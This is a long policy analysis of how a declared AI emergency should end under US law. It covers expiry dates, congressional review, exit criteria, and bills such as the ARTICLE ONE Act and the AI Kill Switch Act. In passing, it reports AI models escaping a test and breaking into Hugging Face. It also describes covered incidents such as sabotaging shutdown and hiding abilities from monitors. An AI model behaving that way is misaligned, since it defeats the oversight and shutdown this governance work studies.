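# How a declared AI emergency should end: expiry dates, review and exit criteria

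## How declared emergencies start, continue and end in US law

Emergency powers are legal authorities that officials may use only in exceptional conditions, such as a war, an epidemic or a terrorist attack. They exist because a crisis may require action within hours, while a legislature may need weeks to pass a law. Governments can declare an emergency quickly and often fail to end it, so an emergency law has to specify how the emergency ends as well as how it starts. After a dangerous incident, or on evidence that one was close, an AI emergency law would let officials order a company to stop training a model, withdraw it from users or shut down systems already running.

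Existing AI rules give little guidance on how a declared emergency should end. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. It finds that only seven have binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and that none fully sets out when the system may start again. General US emergency law is older and far more detailed. Its core is the National Emergencies Act of 1976, now part of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code.

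### What a declaration does

Declaring a national emergency lets a president use standby powers that Congress has already written into many separate statutes. Each of these powers can be used only while a national emergency exists, and the declaration itself adds no new ones. When George W. Bush declared an emergency on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, he listed the provisions he meant to use: six sections of the law on the armed forces, including the authority to call up reservists, and three sections of the law on the Coast Guard.

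The value of an emergency declaration depends on what Congress has already written into other statutes, which for AI is not much. Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, as Perez points out, so a president who declared an AI emergency tomorrow would have to work with statutes written for other purposes.

The law most likely to be used in an AI emergency is probably the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions with foreign parties during a national emergency. To use it, the president must find "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Donald Trump made such a finding on 26 August 2026 about foreign equipment in the high-voltage electricity grid. His order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency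 to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), bars new purchases, imports and installations of foreign-made grid equipment if the energy secretary determines that the supplier has ties to certain foreign governments and that the transaction carries an undue risk, such as sabotage. The secretary has 120 days to publish any rules needed. The order mentions artificial intelligence once, as one of the reasons the country now depends more on electricity.

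The foreign-source requirement would matter a good deal for AI. A model from a foreign laboratory would easily meet it, and foreign customers of an American laboratory might too. A dangerous model that an American company trains in the United States and sells to Americans seems much less likely to meet it.

### The steps of the National Emergencies Act

The president declares the emergency, sends the declaration to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress does not vote on it. The Act does not define an emergency, so there is no statutory test for whether the facts justify declaring one or, later, continuing it.

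The president must next specify the provisions of law that officials will rely on, either in the declaration or in later executive orders. Nobody may exercise any emergency powers until the president has done so. The president must also keep an index of all significant orders, send them to Congress, and report the government's emergency spending within 90 days of the end of each six-month period.

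Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on a resolution to end the emergency. A house can consider a vote without holding one, and the emergency continues even if the house never meets to consider it. For most of the Act's history, neither house did. If a member does introduce a termination resolution, it gets a fast track. The committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the full house votes within three more. The other house then has the same deadlines, for a total of 36 days if both houses pass the same text. If their texts differ, negotiators from the two houses have six days after their appointment to report, and both houses must act within six days of that report. Either house can vote to relax its own deadlines, and since the timetable has the status of an internal rule, either house can also rewrite it.

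A national emergency ends automatically one year after its declaration unless, during the 90 days before that date, the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. The president, who declares the emergency, can therefore also extend it alone, with a short document and no new evidence. Joe Biden's September 2023 notice on the 2001 emergency gave its reason in half a sentence, saying that the terrorist threat continued. It was the twenty-second such notice listed in the U.S. Code under Bush's proclamation, one for each year from 2002, issued by four presidents.

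The president can also end an emergency before its anniversary by issuing a proclamation, and Congress can do so by enacting a joint resolution. The original Act of 1976 gave Congress a stronger tool, the concurrent resolution, which takes effect when both houses pass it and never goes to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by votes that bypass the president. Two years later Congress amended the Act to replace the concurrent resolution with a joint one.

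The president can veto a joint resolution to end an emergency, as with any bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. With every member voting, that means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so an emergency survives if either 146 representatives or 34 senators side with the president. Large majorities in both houses can therefore vote to end an emergency and still fail, while the president needs only one signature to declare it and one a year to continue it.

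### Ending the declaration and ending the measures

Once an emergency ends, officials may no longer exercise the powers that depended on it. Under the Act, however, termination does not affect actions or proceedings still unfinished on that date, proceedings over earlier conduct, or rights, duties and penalties that had already arisen. A company that broke an emergency order in March could still face a penalty in August, even if the president had ended the emergency in June.

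The emergency at the southern border shows how much work can remain after a declaration ends. Trump declared it in February 2019 and used it to move money into building a border wall. He continued it for another year on 15 January 2021. Five days later Biden took office and ended it with one sentence in a proclamation, but the building contracts still had to be dealt with. Biden gave the defence and homeland security departments up to seven days to pause construction, with exceptions for urgent work to avert physical danger, and 60 days to draw up a plan for redirecting the money and ending or repurposing the contracts. Officials also had to work out what stopping each project would cost under its contract.

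Officials can also lift a measure while the declaration stands. Under the grid order of August 2026, the energy secretary may license particular transactions and exempt approved vendors without ending the emergency. Finding out whether an AI emergency "is over" would therefore require checking both the declaration and each order made under it.

### The 90-day public health clock

A public health emergency has a much shorter renewal cycle. Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the health secretary, rather than the president, determines that a disease or other hazard amounts to an emergency. The determination lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the secretary declares that the emergency no longer exists. The secretary can renew it on the same facts any number of times, without a vote in Congress.

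Both timelines in the table start on 26 August 2026. The middle column gives the actual dates for Trump's grid emergency, and the right-hand column gives the dates that would apply if the health secretary had also determined a public health emergency that day.

| Date | National emergency (actual) | Public health emergency (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2026 | President declares it | Secretary determines it |
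| 24 November 2026 | | Lapses unless the secretary renews |
| 22 February 2027 | | Lapses unless the secretary renews again |
| 26 February 2027 | Deadline for each house to meet and consider a vote | |
| 23 May 2027 | | Lapses unless the secretary renews a third time |
| 28 May 2027 | President's 90-day window for a continuation notice opens | |
| 21 August 2027 | | Lapses unless the secretary renews a fourth time |
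| 26 August 2027 | Ends unless the president has given notice; second review by Congress due | |

Over a year, the health secretary has to decide four times whether to renew a public health emergency, while the president decides once whether to renew a national emergency. More frequent decisions give officials more chances to stop, but the same official still makes them, and a secretary can renew out of habit every 90 days as easily as a president can every year. Both kinds of emergency were in force at the same time during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the national one partly depended on the other, because Trump's proclamation of March 2020 let the health secretary waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules only while the public health emergency lasted.

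### Expiry, review, exit criteria and wind-down

These procedures combine expiry dates, renewals and reviews, which are easy to confuse. An expiry date, or sunset, is the date on which a declaration or power lapses unless someone renews it. For a public health emergency, for example, that date comes after 90 days. A review is a scheduled examination of whether an emergency should continue, and it does not have to end the emergency. The six-monthly meeting of each house is a review, and the emergency continues even if the meeting never takes place.

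An exit criterion is a stated fact about the world that, once established, requires the emergency to end. The National Emergencies Act has none, but two recent AI bills come close to having one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until "strong national safeguards are in place" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Another Sanders bill would pause work on advanced AI systems until new safety regulations exist (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). It is fairly easy to check whether a regulation exists, but someone has to judge whether safeguards are "strong", so a law with that kind of criterion also has to name who decides.

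A wind-down is the period and steps by which people and agencies relying on emergency measures return to ordinary rules. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 provided a generous wind-down of two years from enactment. Presidents had left old emergencies in force for decades, and agencies had come to rely on the powers attached to them. The Act ended those powers on 14 September 1978. This delay gave officials and legislators time to replace any they still needed.

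Congress could combine these devices differently for AI, but a later statute overrides the 1976 rules on declaring and ending national emergencies only if it refers to them specifically and declares that it supersedes them. If an AI law relied on a presidential declaration and set a 60-day limit without that language, it might be unclear whether the one-year limit still applied. Congress could avoid the problem by including an express override or by creating a separate kind of emergency with its own time limit, as it did for public health.

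### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that "in my view, AI is a national emergency" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*). He demanded action from Congress and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". The speech changed no law, and no vote followed. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September.

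As of 4 December, no president was known to have declared AI itself a national emergency. The closest is Trump's August grid order, which concerns electrical equipment.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, when Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill. Gioino notes that the majority will decide which bills get votes and which chief executives have to testify. This gives Democrats considerable influence over whether Congress holds its emergency reviews, and the first review of the grid emergency is due in February. But to end an emergency that Trump wants to keep, or to enact an AI emergency law over his veto, they would need enough Republican votes to reach two-thirds of each house.

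Federal policy on the most capable models relies on developers' cooperation. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026 without declaring an emergency in it. He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials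 define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

A developer can leave an arrangement of this kind at any time, so it hardly needs a rule for ending it. The missing rules start to matter when the government compels developers to act, which it has already done once. An export-control directive led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June, and in Perez's reading the order supplied no legal basis for that directive.

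The administration has since added deadlines to its voluntary approach, but only for setting up controls. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Participants also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat". That assessment covers cryptography and is not an official finding about AI in general.

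If Congress writes an AI emergency law, it will have to choose among three ways to end the emergency. Under automatic expiry, the emergency lapses on a fixed date unless Congress votes to extend it. Under executive discretion, the president or a responsible agency ends it after judging that the danger has passed. Under stated conditions, the law specifies which facts, once established, require the emergency to end.

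## The case for automatic expiry unless the legislature approves

Under current law, a national emergency continues if Congress does nothing. Supporters of automatic expiry want a declaration to lapse after a few weeks unless both houses vote to keep it. The president could still declare an emergency and act within hours.

Supporters of automatic expiry argue that the reason for acting without Congress soon stops applying. A few weeks into a crisis, Congress can pass a law, so anyone who still wants extraordinary power should have to win a majority for it, as with any other change in the law.

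A president who holds extra powers has little reason to give them up, and members of Congress gain little by reopening an emergency that most voters have forgotten. Inaction is therefore likely under any rule, so lawmakers have to decide what happens when no one acts. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024), a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, testified that presidents had declared 79 emergencies under the 1976 Act, that 43 were still in force, and that the average duration was about ten years.

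Those figures show how long emergencies last, but not whether Congress would have ended them. Most of the 43 emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, and Senator Rand Paul, who doubts that sanctions work, told the same hearing that he expected most members to vote for them.

Automatic expiry would raise the number of votes a president needs to keep an emergency in force. At present, 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough, because either group can sustain a veto. Under automatic expiry, the president would need 218 representatives as well as 51 senators (or 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote). Trump declared the 2019 border emergency after Congress had refused him money for the wall. Under automatic expiry, he would have needed the same Congress to approve it within weeks.

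A vote could also help a president. Satya Thallam, a former Senate aide who worked on a 2019 reform bill, told the hearing that approval would put Congress's authority behind the emergency and force members to take a position. Paul likewise thought sanctions would be stronger if Congress had voted for them.

### The ARTICLE ONE Act

On 20 August 2026, U.S. Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced a bill to this effect, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). In the announcement from Roy's office, *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), Roy pointed to the COVID-19 emergency, and Cohen complained that an emergency from Jimmy Carter's presidency was still in force.

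Congress has considered this proposal for years. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) described a Senate version that would have reversed the existing rule, so that emergencies would end unless Congress approved them. In September 2024, a House committee approved an earlier ARTICLE ONE Act by unanimous voice vote, and a Senate committee approved matching provisions by 13 votes to 1, according to a coalition letter that the Niskanen Center, a think tank, published that year. The House bill never reached the floor, according to an August 2026 newsletter from Steve Cohen's office.

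Suppose the bill were law and a president declared an AI emergency on 1 March 2027. The declaration would last 30 calendar days, not counting 1 March, so it would end after 31 March unless Congress had enacted a joint resolution approving it. The president would also have to sign the resolution, and presumably would if they wanted the emergency.

Congress would have to approve the powers as well as the declaration. The president would list the laws that officials would use, and the resolution could approve all or part of that list. If Congress left out a law, officials would lose that power after 30 days, and the president could not use it again in that emergency for the rest of the term. A power that the president added later would expire after its own 30 days unless Congress approved it.

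This part of the ARTICLE ONE Act could be very useful in an AI emergency. Congress could accept that an emergency existed and still refuse specific powers, such as the power in the Communications Act of 1934 to take over or close communications facilities. All three witnesses at the Senate hearing named that power among their main worries. But the resolution cannot contain anything else, so members would need an ordinary bill, rather than the fast procedure, to shorten the emergency or add an exit criterion.

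In the March example, a member could introduce the resolution on the first day. If a committee had not reported it after ten calendar days, it would leave the committee automatically. Senators could then move to take it up. Debate would be limited to four hours on that motion and ten on the resolution, so opponents could not block it with unlimited debate (a filibuster). The House could take it up from the third legislative day after it left committee, with two hours of debate. Whichever house acted second would skip the committee stage.

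Both houses could finish by 31 March, but the bill sets no date for a final vote, so someone has to move for one. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that supports the reform, explained in *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* (2023) that the procedure lets any member force a vote. If nobody forced one, the emergency would end.

Approval would keep the emergency in force until 1 March 2028. To extend it further, the president would have to issue a renewal order and Congress would have to enact another resolution each year. Emergencies already in force when the bill became law would have to meet the same requirements at their next renewal.

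If Congress does not approve an emergency, the bill prohibits the president from declaring another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of the term. Without this rule, a president could declare a new 30-day emergency every month. But the bill does not define the phrase, and with AI, disputes over its meaning could arise quickly. It is unclear whether circumstances would count as new if the company whose model prompted the emergency released a more capable successor, or if a second company built a model with the same dangerous ability.

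The bar also seems to penalize a president who ends an emergency early, because, read literally, it applies whenever the 30 days pass without approval. If a president ended an AI emergency on day ten because engineers had fixed the problem, and the fix later failed, they might be unable to declare it again.

The largest exception is for emergencies that use only IEEPA powers. The president alone could still renew these each year under the 1976 rules. An emergency would lose this exemption if the president added powers from any other emergency law. Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Senate hearing that more than 90 per cent of the emergencies then in effect were based on IEEPA, and Goitein counted only three unrelated to it. Cohen's own example, the emergency over Iran that Carter declared in 1979, is an IEEPA emergency, so the president could still renew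 it alone under Cohen's bill.

Goitein defended exempting IEEPA because Congress would otherwise have to vote about 40 times a year on sanctions, and she wanted a separate bill to deal with IEEPA's other problems. Paul replied that Congress could group sanctions into packages, and that the reform would not cover most emergencies if it left IEEPA out. Goitein's argument makes sense for dozens of long-running sanctions programmes, but it is a weak reason to exempt an AI emergency, which would add only one vote. A president would probably use IEEPA first, so an AI emergency law would have to state that its deadline applies to IEEPA orders.

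### The stricter limits in H.R. 3908

In June 2025, Cohen had introduced a stricter bill, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 3908, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It also requires Congress to approve the declaration and the powers, and to vote again each year, but adds limits on how officials may use the powers and how long an emergency may last.

| Rule | ARTICLE ONE Act | H.R. 3908 |
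|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 30 calendar days | 20 days on which each house sits |
| Maximum length | None, if Congress keeps renewing | Five years |
| New declaration after Congress fails to approve | Not over "the same circumstances" during that president's term | Not over "substantially the same circumstances" during that president's term |
| Use of the powers | No general limit, but Congress can refuse individual powers | Only to address the declared emergency |
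| Emergencies using only IEEPA powers | Exempt | Exempt, even if the president adds certain sanctions laws |
| Progress reports | At least every six months | At least every three months |

Under current law, declaring an emergency about one subject gives the president nearly all of the 137 emergency powers Goitein counted, whether or not they relate to that subject. H.R. 3908 would address this weakness by requiring the powers used to relate to the emergency. A president who declared an emergency over a dangerous AI model could not use it to take control of domestic transport for unrelated reasons. The bill does not specify who would judge whether a power was related enough, but in practice it would probably be a court.

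Under a second limit, the president could not use emergency powers to fund a project if Congress had refused to fund it after the events that led to the emergency. For instance, if Congress had rejected a new government computing centre after an AI incident, the president could not then build it with emergency funds.

Counting only the days on which Congress sits gives members more time, but it can also give the president much more time without a vote. If each house sat four days a week, 20 sitting days would take five weeks. A five-week summer recess in the middle would extend that to ten weeks.

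After five years, an emergency would end even if Congress wanted to renew it, and no president could declare another over substantially the same circumstances. Goitein argues for such a cap on the grounds that an emergency lasting five years has become a normal condition, which Congress should handle through permanent law. This seems right for AI if Congress passes that law in time. If it does not, officials would lose their emergency powers no matter how dangerous the situation had become.

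The IEEPA exemption in H.R. 3908 also has a drafting problem. It preserves the rules in force before the enactment of the "Congressional Power of the Purse Act", which is not this bill's title. The wording looks like a leftover from another bill, and Congress would have to correct it before anyone could rely on the exemption.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Both bills require only a simple majority for each renewal, even the fourth or fifth. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman thought that simple-majority renewals would let emergencies become routine. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that each extension should need a larger majority than the last. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001, mainly about the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence.

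Under his plan the executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

The table shows how this works for an emergency declared on 1 March 2027 in a country with one chamber of 100 seats. In this example, the chamber is in session, every member votes and the first extension lasts two months.

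| Date of vote | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end it | New end date if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 8 March 2027 | 51 | 50 | 8 May |
| By 8 May | 60 | 41 | 8 July |
| By 8 July | 70 | 31 | 8 September |
| By 8 September, then every two months | 80 | 21 | Two months later |

Suppose 90 members support the emergency in March and support falls by eight at each vote. It passes with 90 votes, then 82, then 74. In September it gets only 66 of the 80 votes it needs, and the emergency ends. Under a simple-majority rule with the same two-month extensions, it would last until January 2028, when support would fall to 50.

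Ackerman expected the thresholds to affect behaviour well before the final vote. A president who knew he would soon need opposition votes would use the powers more cautiously. Members who had supported the emergency could later vote against it without looking careless about security. The governing party would also find it harder to campaign as the country's sole protector if the emergency depended on the opposition's consent.

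His rule on new emergencies is more flexible than the bar in either bill. If an emergency ended when it needed an 80 per cent vote to continue, a new one would also need 80 per cent at first. The threshold would fall to 70 per cent after two months, and later to 60 and 50. The government could respond if the danger returned, but could not restart the emergency the next day with a bare majority.

Ackerman also criticized Poland's constitution for allowing only one extension of an emergency and then ending it regardless of actual conditions. He thought such a gap between law and reality encourages officials to break the law. The same criticism applies to the five-year cap in H.R. 3908.

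Requiring a larger majority for each renewal works best when the danger fades or when everyone can see that it has not. After a terrorist attack, months without another one are some evidence that the country is safer. But an AI danger could grow during a quiet period, for example if more and more people copied a stolen model. Twenty-one members could then end the emergency even though most of their colleagues, and most experts, thought it more necessary than before.

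Ackerman's thresholds also face a legal obstacle in the United States. He designed them for a constitution. If Congress put them in an ordinary statute, a later Congress could repeal them by simple majority with the president's signature, or with enough votes to override a veto. South Africa, which Ackerman cites as the first country to adopt a version of the idea, put its 60 per cent requirement in its constitution.

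### An AI programme with an end date

At least one AI bill already contains an expiry date. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, shows no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

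Seven years is a reasonable length for a testing programme, but it would be far too long for emergency orders. The bill bans deployment by developers who do not take part in the programme, but it does not explain what happens to the ban when the programme ends.

Inaction has a different effect elsewhere in S. 2938. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. If Congress did nothing, the old threshold would stay in force, even if developers had learned to build equally dangerous systems with less computing power. Requiring approval protects companies from an agency that keeps widening its own powers, but it can leave a safety rule out of date.

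### Can Congress decide in time?

A severe attack on power or communications networks might prevent Congress from meeting. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, if an attack or other emergency makes Congress physically unable to convene, the 30 days start only on the first day it does convene. This solves that problem, but the bill does not name anyone to decide when Congress is "physically unable", and the president could act without a vote for as long as that lasted. Ackerman points to Germany, where a joint committee of members from both chambers can stand in for the full legislature.

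The 30 days keep running during an ordinary recess, though congressional leaders can recall members if they think the public interest requires it. If Congress could meet but was deadlocked, the emergency would lapse. Thallam replies that a president should be able to win support for a self-evident emergency. That is a fair answer for an earthquake or an invasion, but an AI danger may be visible only in classified tests or one company's records.

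A harder objection is that members may lack the technical evidence to decide. Both bills require the president to send Congress a report with each declaration, covering the circumstances, planned actions and expected duration. Congress could also request more information. But a duty to report may achieve little by itself. Goitein told the Senate hearing that, outside IEEPA emergencies, the executive branch appeared to have sent none of the required spending reports for more than 20 years. She suggested that Congress could withhold funds until reports arrive.

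Even a complete report would come from the side that wants to keep the powers. Ackerman would give opposition members a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all government documents. They would brief their colleagues before each vote, in secret if necessary. An AI law would also need technical experts who work for neither the president nor the company under the order, and neither bill provides them.

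When legislators remain unsure, the default decides the outcome, and the case for expiry assumes that keeping an emergency too long is usually worse than ending it too early. That is reasonable for broad powers over people and property, but some AI orders are different. If officials keep a model off the market for an extra month, the company loses money and its customers go without a useful product. If an order lapses a month early and the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. For such orders, a short extension while legislators examine the evidence might be safer than immediate expiry.

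Thirty days may also be the wrong length. Thallam conceded that any fixed limit is arbitrary and that a president can do a lot of damage in 30 days, though he thought 30 to 60 days was about right. Goitein preferred 30 days, which gives the president time for a first response and Congress time to see how that response is going. Paul thought even 30 days was too long for some powers, such as sending troops into cities.

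For AI, the right time limit probably depends on the order. Thirty days is a long time for hospitals to go without a system they already use, but it may be too short to investigate why a model escaped its controls. A law could set a separate deadline for each type of order, with perhaps seven days for a shutdown and 60 for a ban on releasing a new model. The one-year period after Congress's first approval is harder to justify, because by the end of it officials may be enforcing an order about a model that its developer has already replaced. Ackerman's two-month extensions would require another vote much sooner.

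## The case for letting the executive decide when to end it

Setting a separate deadline for each type of AI order would require Congress to guess how long each danger will last. Executive discretion removes the need to guess, because officials can observe how long the danger lasts before deciding.

Few people in Congress openly defend letting the executive decide when an emergency ends. All three witnesses at the 2024 Senate hearing wanted reform. The fullest defence comes from the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. Their *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the government's responses to the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis.

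### Posner and Vermeule's argument

Posner and Vermeule think we should ask which institutions can manage a crisis before asking which ones should. They take from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s, the idea that legislatures and courts "come too late". Before a crisis, no group in Congress gains much by preparing for it. Once the crisis starts, two chambers with hundreds of members cannot keep up with events. So executive officials act first, usually under old statutes written for other purposes, and then ask Congress for more power, which bargains but gives them most of what they want.

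The executive may also know more than it can fully explain to Congress. In both crises the threat was complex and experts disagreed about it. The executive could have the same advantage in judging whether an AI emergency is over. An official who reads intelligence reports could learn weeks before most members of Congress that a stolen model had spread to new groups. But developers hold much of the technical evidence about AI, so the executive may still know less than the company it has shut down.

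Discretion also lets officials change course. The 2008 bailout law let the Treasury buy mortgage-related assets or invest in banks. The Bush administration switched from buying assets to investing in banks, and the Obama administration switched back, without a new vote in Congress. Officials in an AI emergency could likewise restore a model to hospitals first and everyone else later, then withdraw it again if engineers found another flaw.

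The bailout also shows what can go wrong when an emergency measure depends on a vote. On 29 September 2008 the House rejected the first version, and share prices fell sharply. One Republican member said his colleagues most wanted the bill to pass while they voted against it, and too many of them voted that way for it to pass. A vote to renew an AI emergency could fail in the same way and leave a company free to switch a dangerous model back on.

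Congress did pass a bailout about two weeks after the administration proposed it, well within the 30 days that the ARTICLE ONE Act would allow. Posner and Vermeule's theory also suggests that an accidental lapse is unlikely, because they argue that legislators in a crisis have no real choice but to approve most of what the executive wants, even when the other party controls Congress. If they are right, a compulsory vote would rarely end an emergency too early, and Congress could still use it to improve the powers it grants. In 2001 Congress let the president use force only against those who had aided the attacks, and it added an expiry date to surveillance powers in the Patriot Act.

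The theory fits AI less well when the danger is hidden. Both crises it draws on began with events everyone could see, and public alarm then pushed Congress to act. Members whose voters had seen no damage would feel much less pressure to renew an AI emergency, so an early lapse seems most likely in this case.

Posner and Vermeule say their analysis has indirect and "largely negative" implications for what governments should do. They show what Congress does badly in a crisis, but not how long a president should keep emergency powers. Much of their case depends on speed, which matters most in the first days.

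### End dates and adversaries

If the government publishes an end date, an adversary knows how long to wait. Suppose the government ordered cloud companies to refuse service to a group that had stolen a model, and the order expired on 31 March. The group could keep the model's weights and wait until April to rent the computers it needed. A company under a 30-day order might also wait it out, using the time for legal challenges instead of repairs.

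Sanctions depend on similar expectations. A foreign government is more likely to give way if it expects the restrictions to last until it does, and a bank is more likely to drop a sanctioned customer for good if it does not expect the business to be legal again next month.

But sanctions under IEEPA already have a published end date, the anniversary of the declaration, and their targets have little reason to wait for it because presidents nearly always renew. An adversary has reason to wait for an end date only if it thinks renewal is unlikely. A large vote in Congress to continue an emergency might deter an adversary more than an open-ended order from a president who is about to leave office.

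If restrictions have a fixed end date, an opponent can simply wait for it. This is a fairly strong argument for letting the executive decide when to end restrictions meant to wear an opponent down. It is much weaker when the danger is a flaw in a company's own model, which will still be there on the end date unless someone has fixed it. A model that could hide a dangerous ability until the restrictions ended would be an exception.

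### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, shows what executive discretion could look like for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also cites the June action against Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

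The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. They would have to keep the ability to stop the system from answering requests, cut off its users or shut it down, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do any of these. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the government would have no switch of its own.

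The trigger is the secretary's determination, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control, such as a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

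Incidents during structured testing do not count. This might exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out.

The past tense in "has occurred" makes an order hard to end. An order based on an incident in March would keep its legal basis in August even if the danger had passed. If the bill required a continuing risk, the order would lose that basis once the risk ended. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk of a covered incident" only in its provisions on the shutdown tools that companies must maintain.

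The secretary may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which should prevent a full shutdown when suspending a few accounts would be enough. The wording limits what the secretary may order but creates no duty to review an order later. It would therefore give little support to a company arguing that a shutdown that was proportionate in March is excessive by August because the incident has become less immediate.

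After the order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance through audits, inspections or similar checks, but they do not have to check whether the system has become safe.

The secretary must report to Congress what incident led to the order, what actions it requires and which company it covers. The bill sets no deadline for this report and doesn't require an estimate of how long the order will last. It also doesn't require a later report, so Congress may not learn why an order is still in force.

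The table shows the appeal deadlines for an order issued at noon on 1 March 2027, if the company uses all the time it has.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027, noon | Secretary issues the order |
| 3 March, noon | Company's last chance to ask the secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force meanwhile |
| 8 March | Secretary's deadline to decide; silence counts as refusal |
| 30 April | Company's last day to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
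| After 30 April | The bill provides no further step |

A company would have 15 days to report an incident to the secretary but only 48 hours to contest an order, so it might have to object before its engineers knew what had happened. Treating the secretary's silence as refusal at least keeps a request from going undecided, but it also lets the secretary refuse without giving reasons, which the company and the judges would need.

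The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no duty to renew it and no test for letting the system run again. The secretary could presumably lift an order at any time, but would not have to, even after the company had fixed the fault. A company that restarted its system without permission would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors did not discuss how an order would end in their announcement.

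As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and there was no known amended version. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If it fails, a similar bill may well follow, since mandatory kill switches are among the ideas with growing support in both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

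### Court review of an order that has outlived its reason

If the company challenges the March order in the D.C. Circuit in time, the judges could decide whether a covered incident had occurred, whether the bill applied to this company and whether a full shutdown was proportionate. They could strike down an order that the law never authorized, as the Supreme Court did with Trump's tariffs under IEEPA. But courts normally judge an agency's decision on the evidence the agency had at the time. If the order was justified on 1 March, proof that engineers repaired the model in June would not make the original decision unlawful.

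By June the company would also have missed the 60-day deadline. It could ask the secretary to lift the order and sue if the secretary refused, but it is unclear whether a court would hear that case. The government would probably argue that Congress had allowed only one challenge, within 60 days. Federal courts can compel an agency to do what the law requires, but nothing in the bill requires the secretary to lift an order. The company could also restart the model and defend itself in penalty proceedings, but few companies would risk that at $20 million a day.

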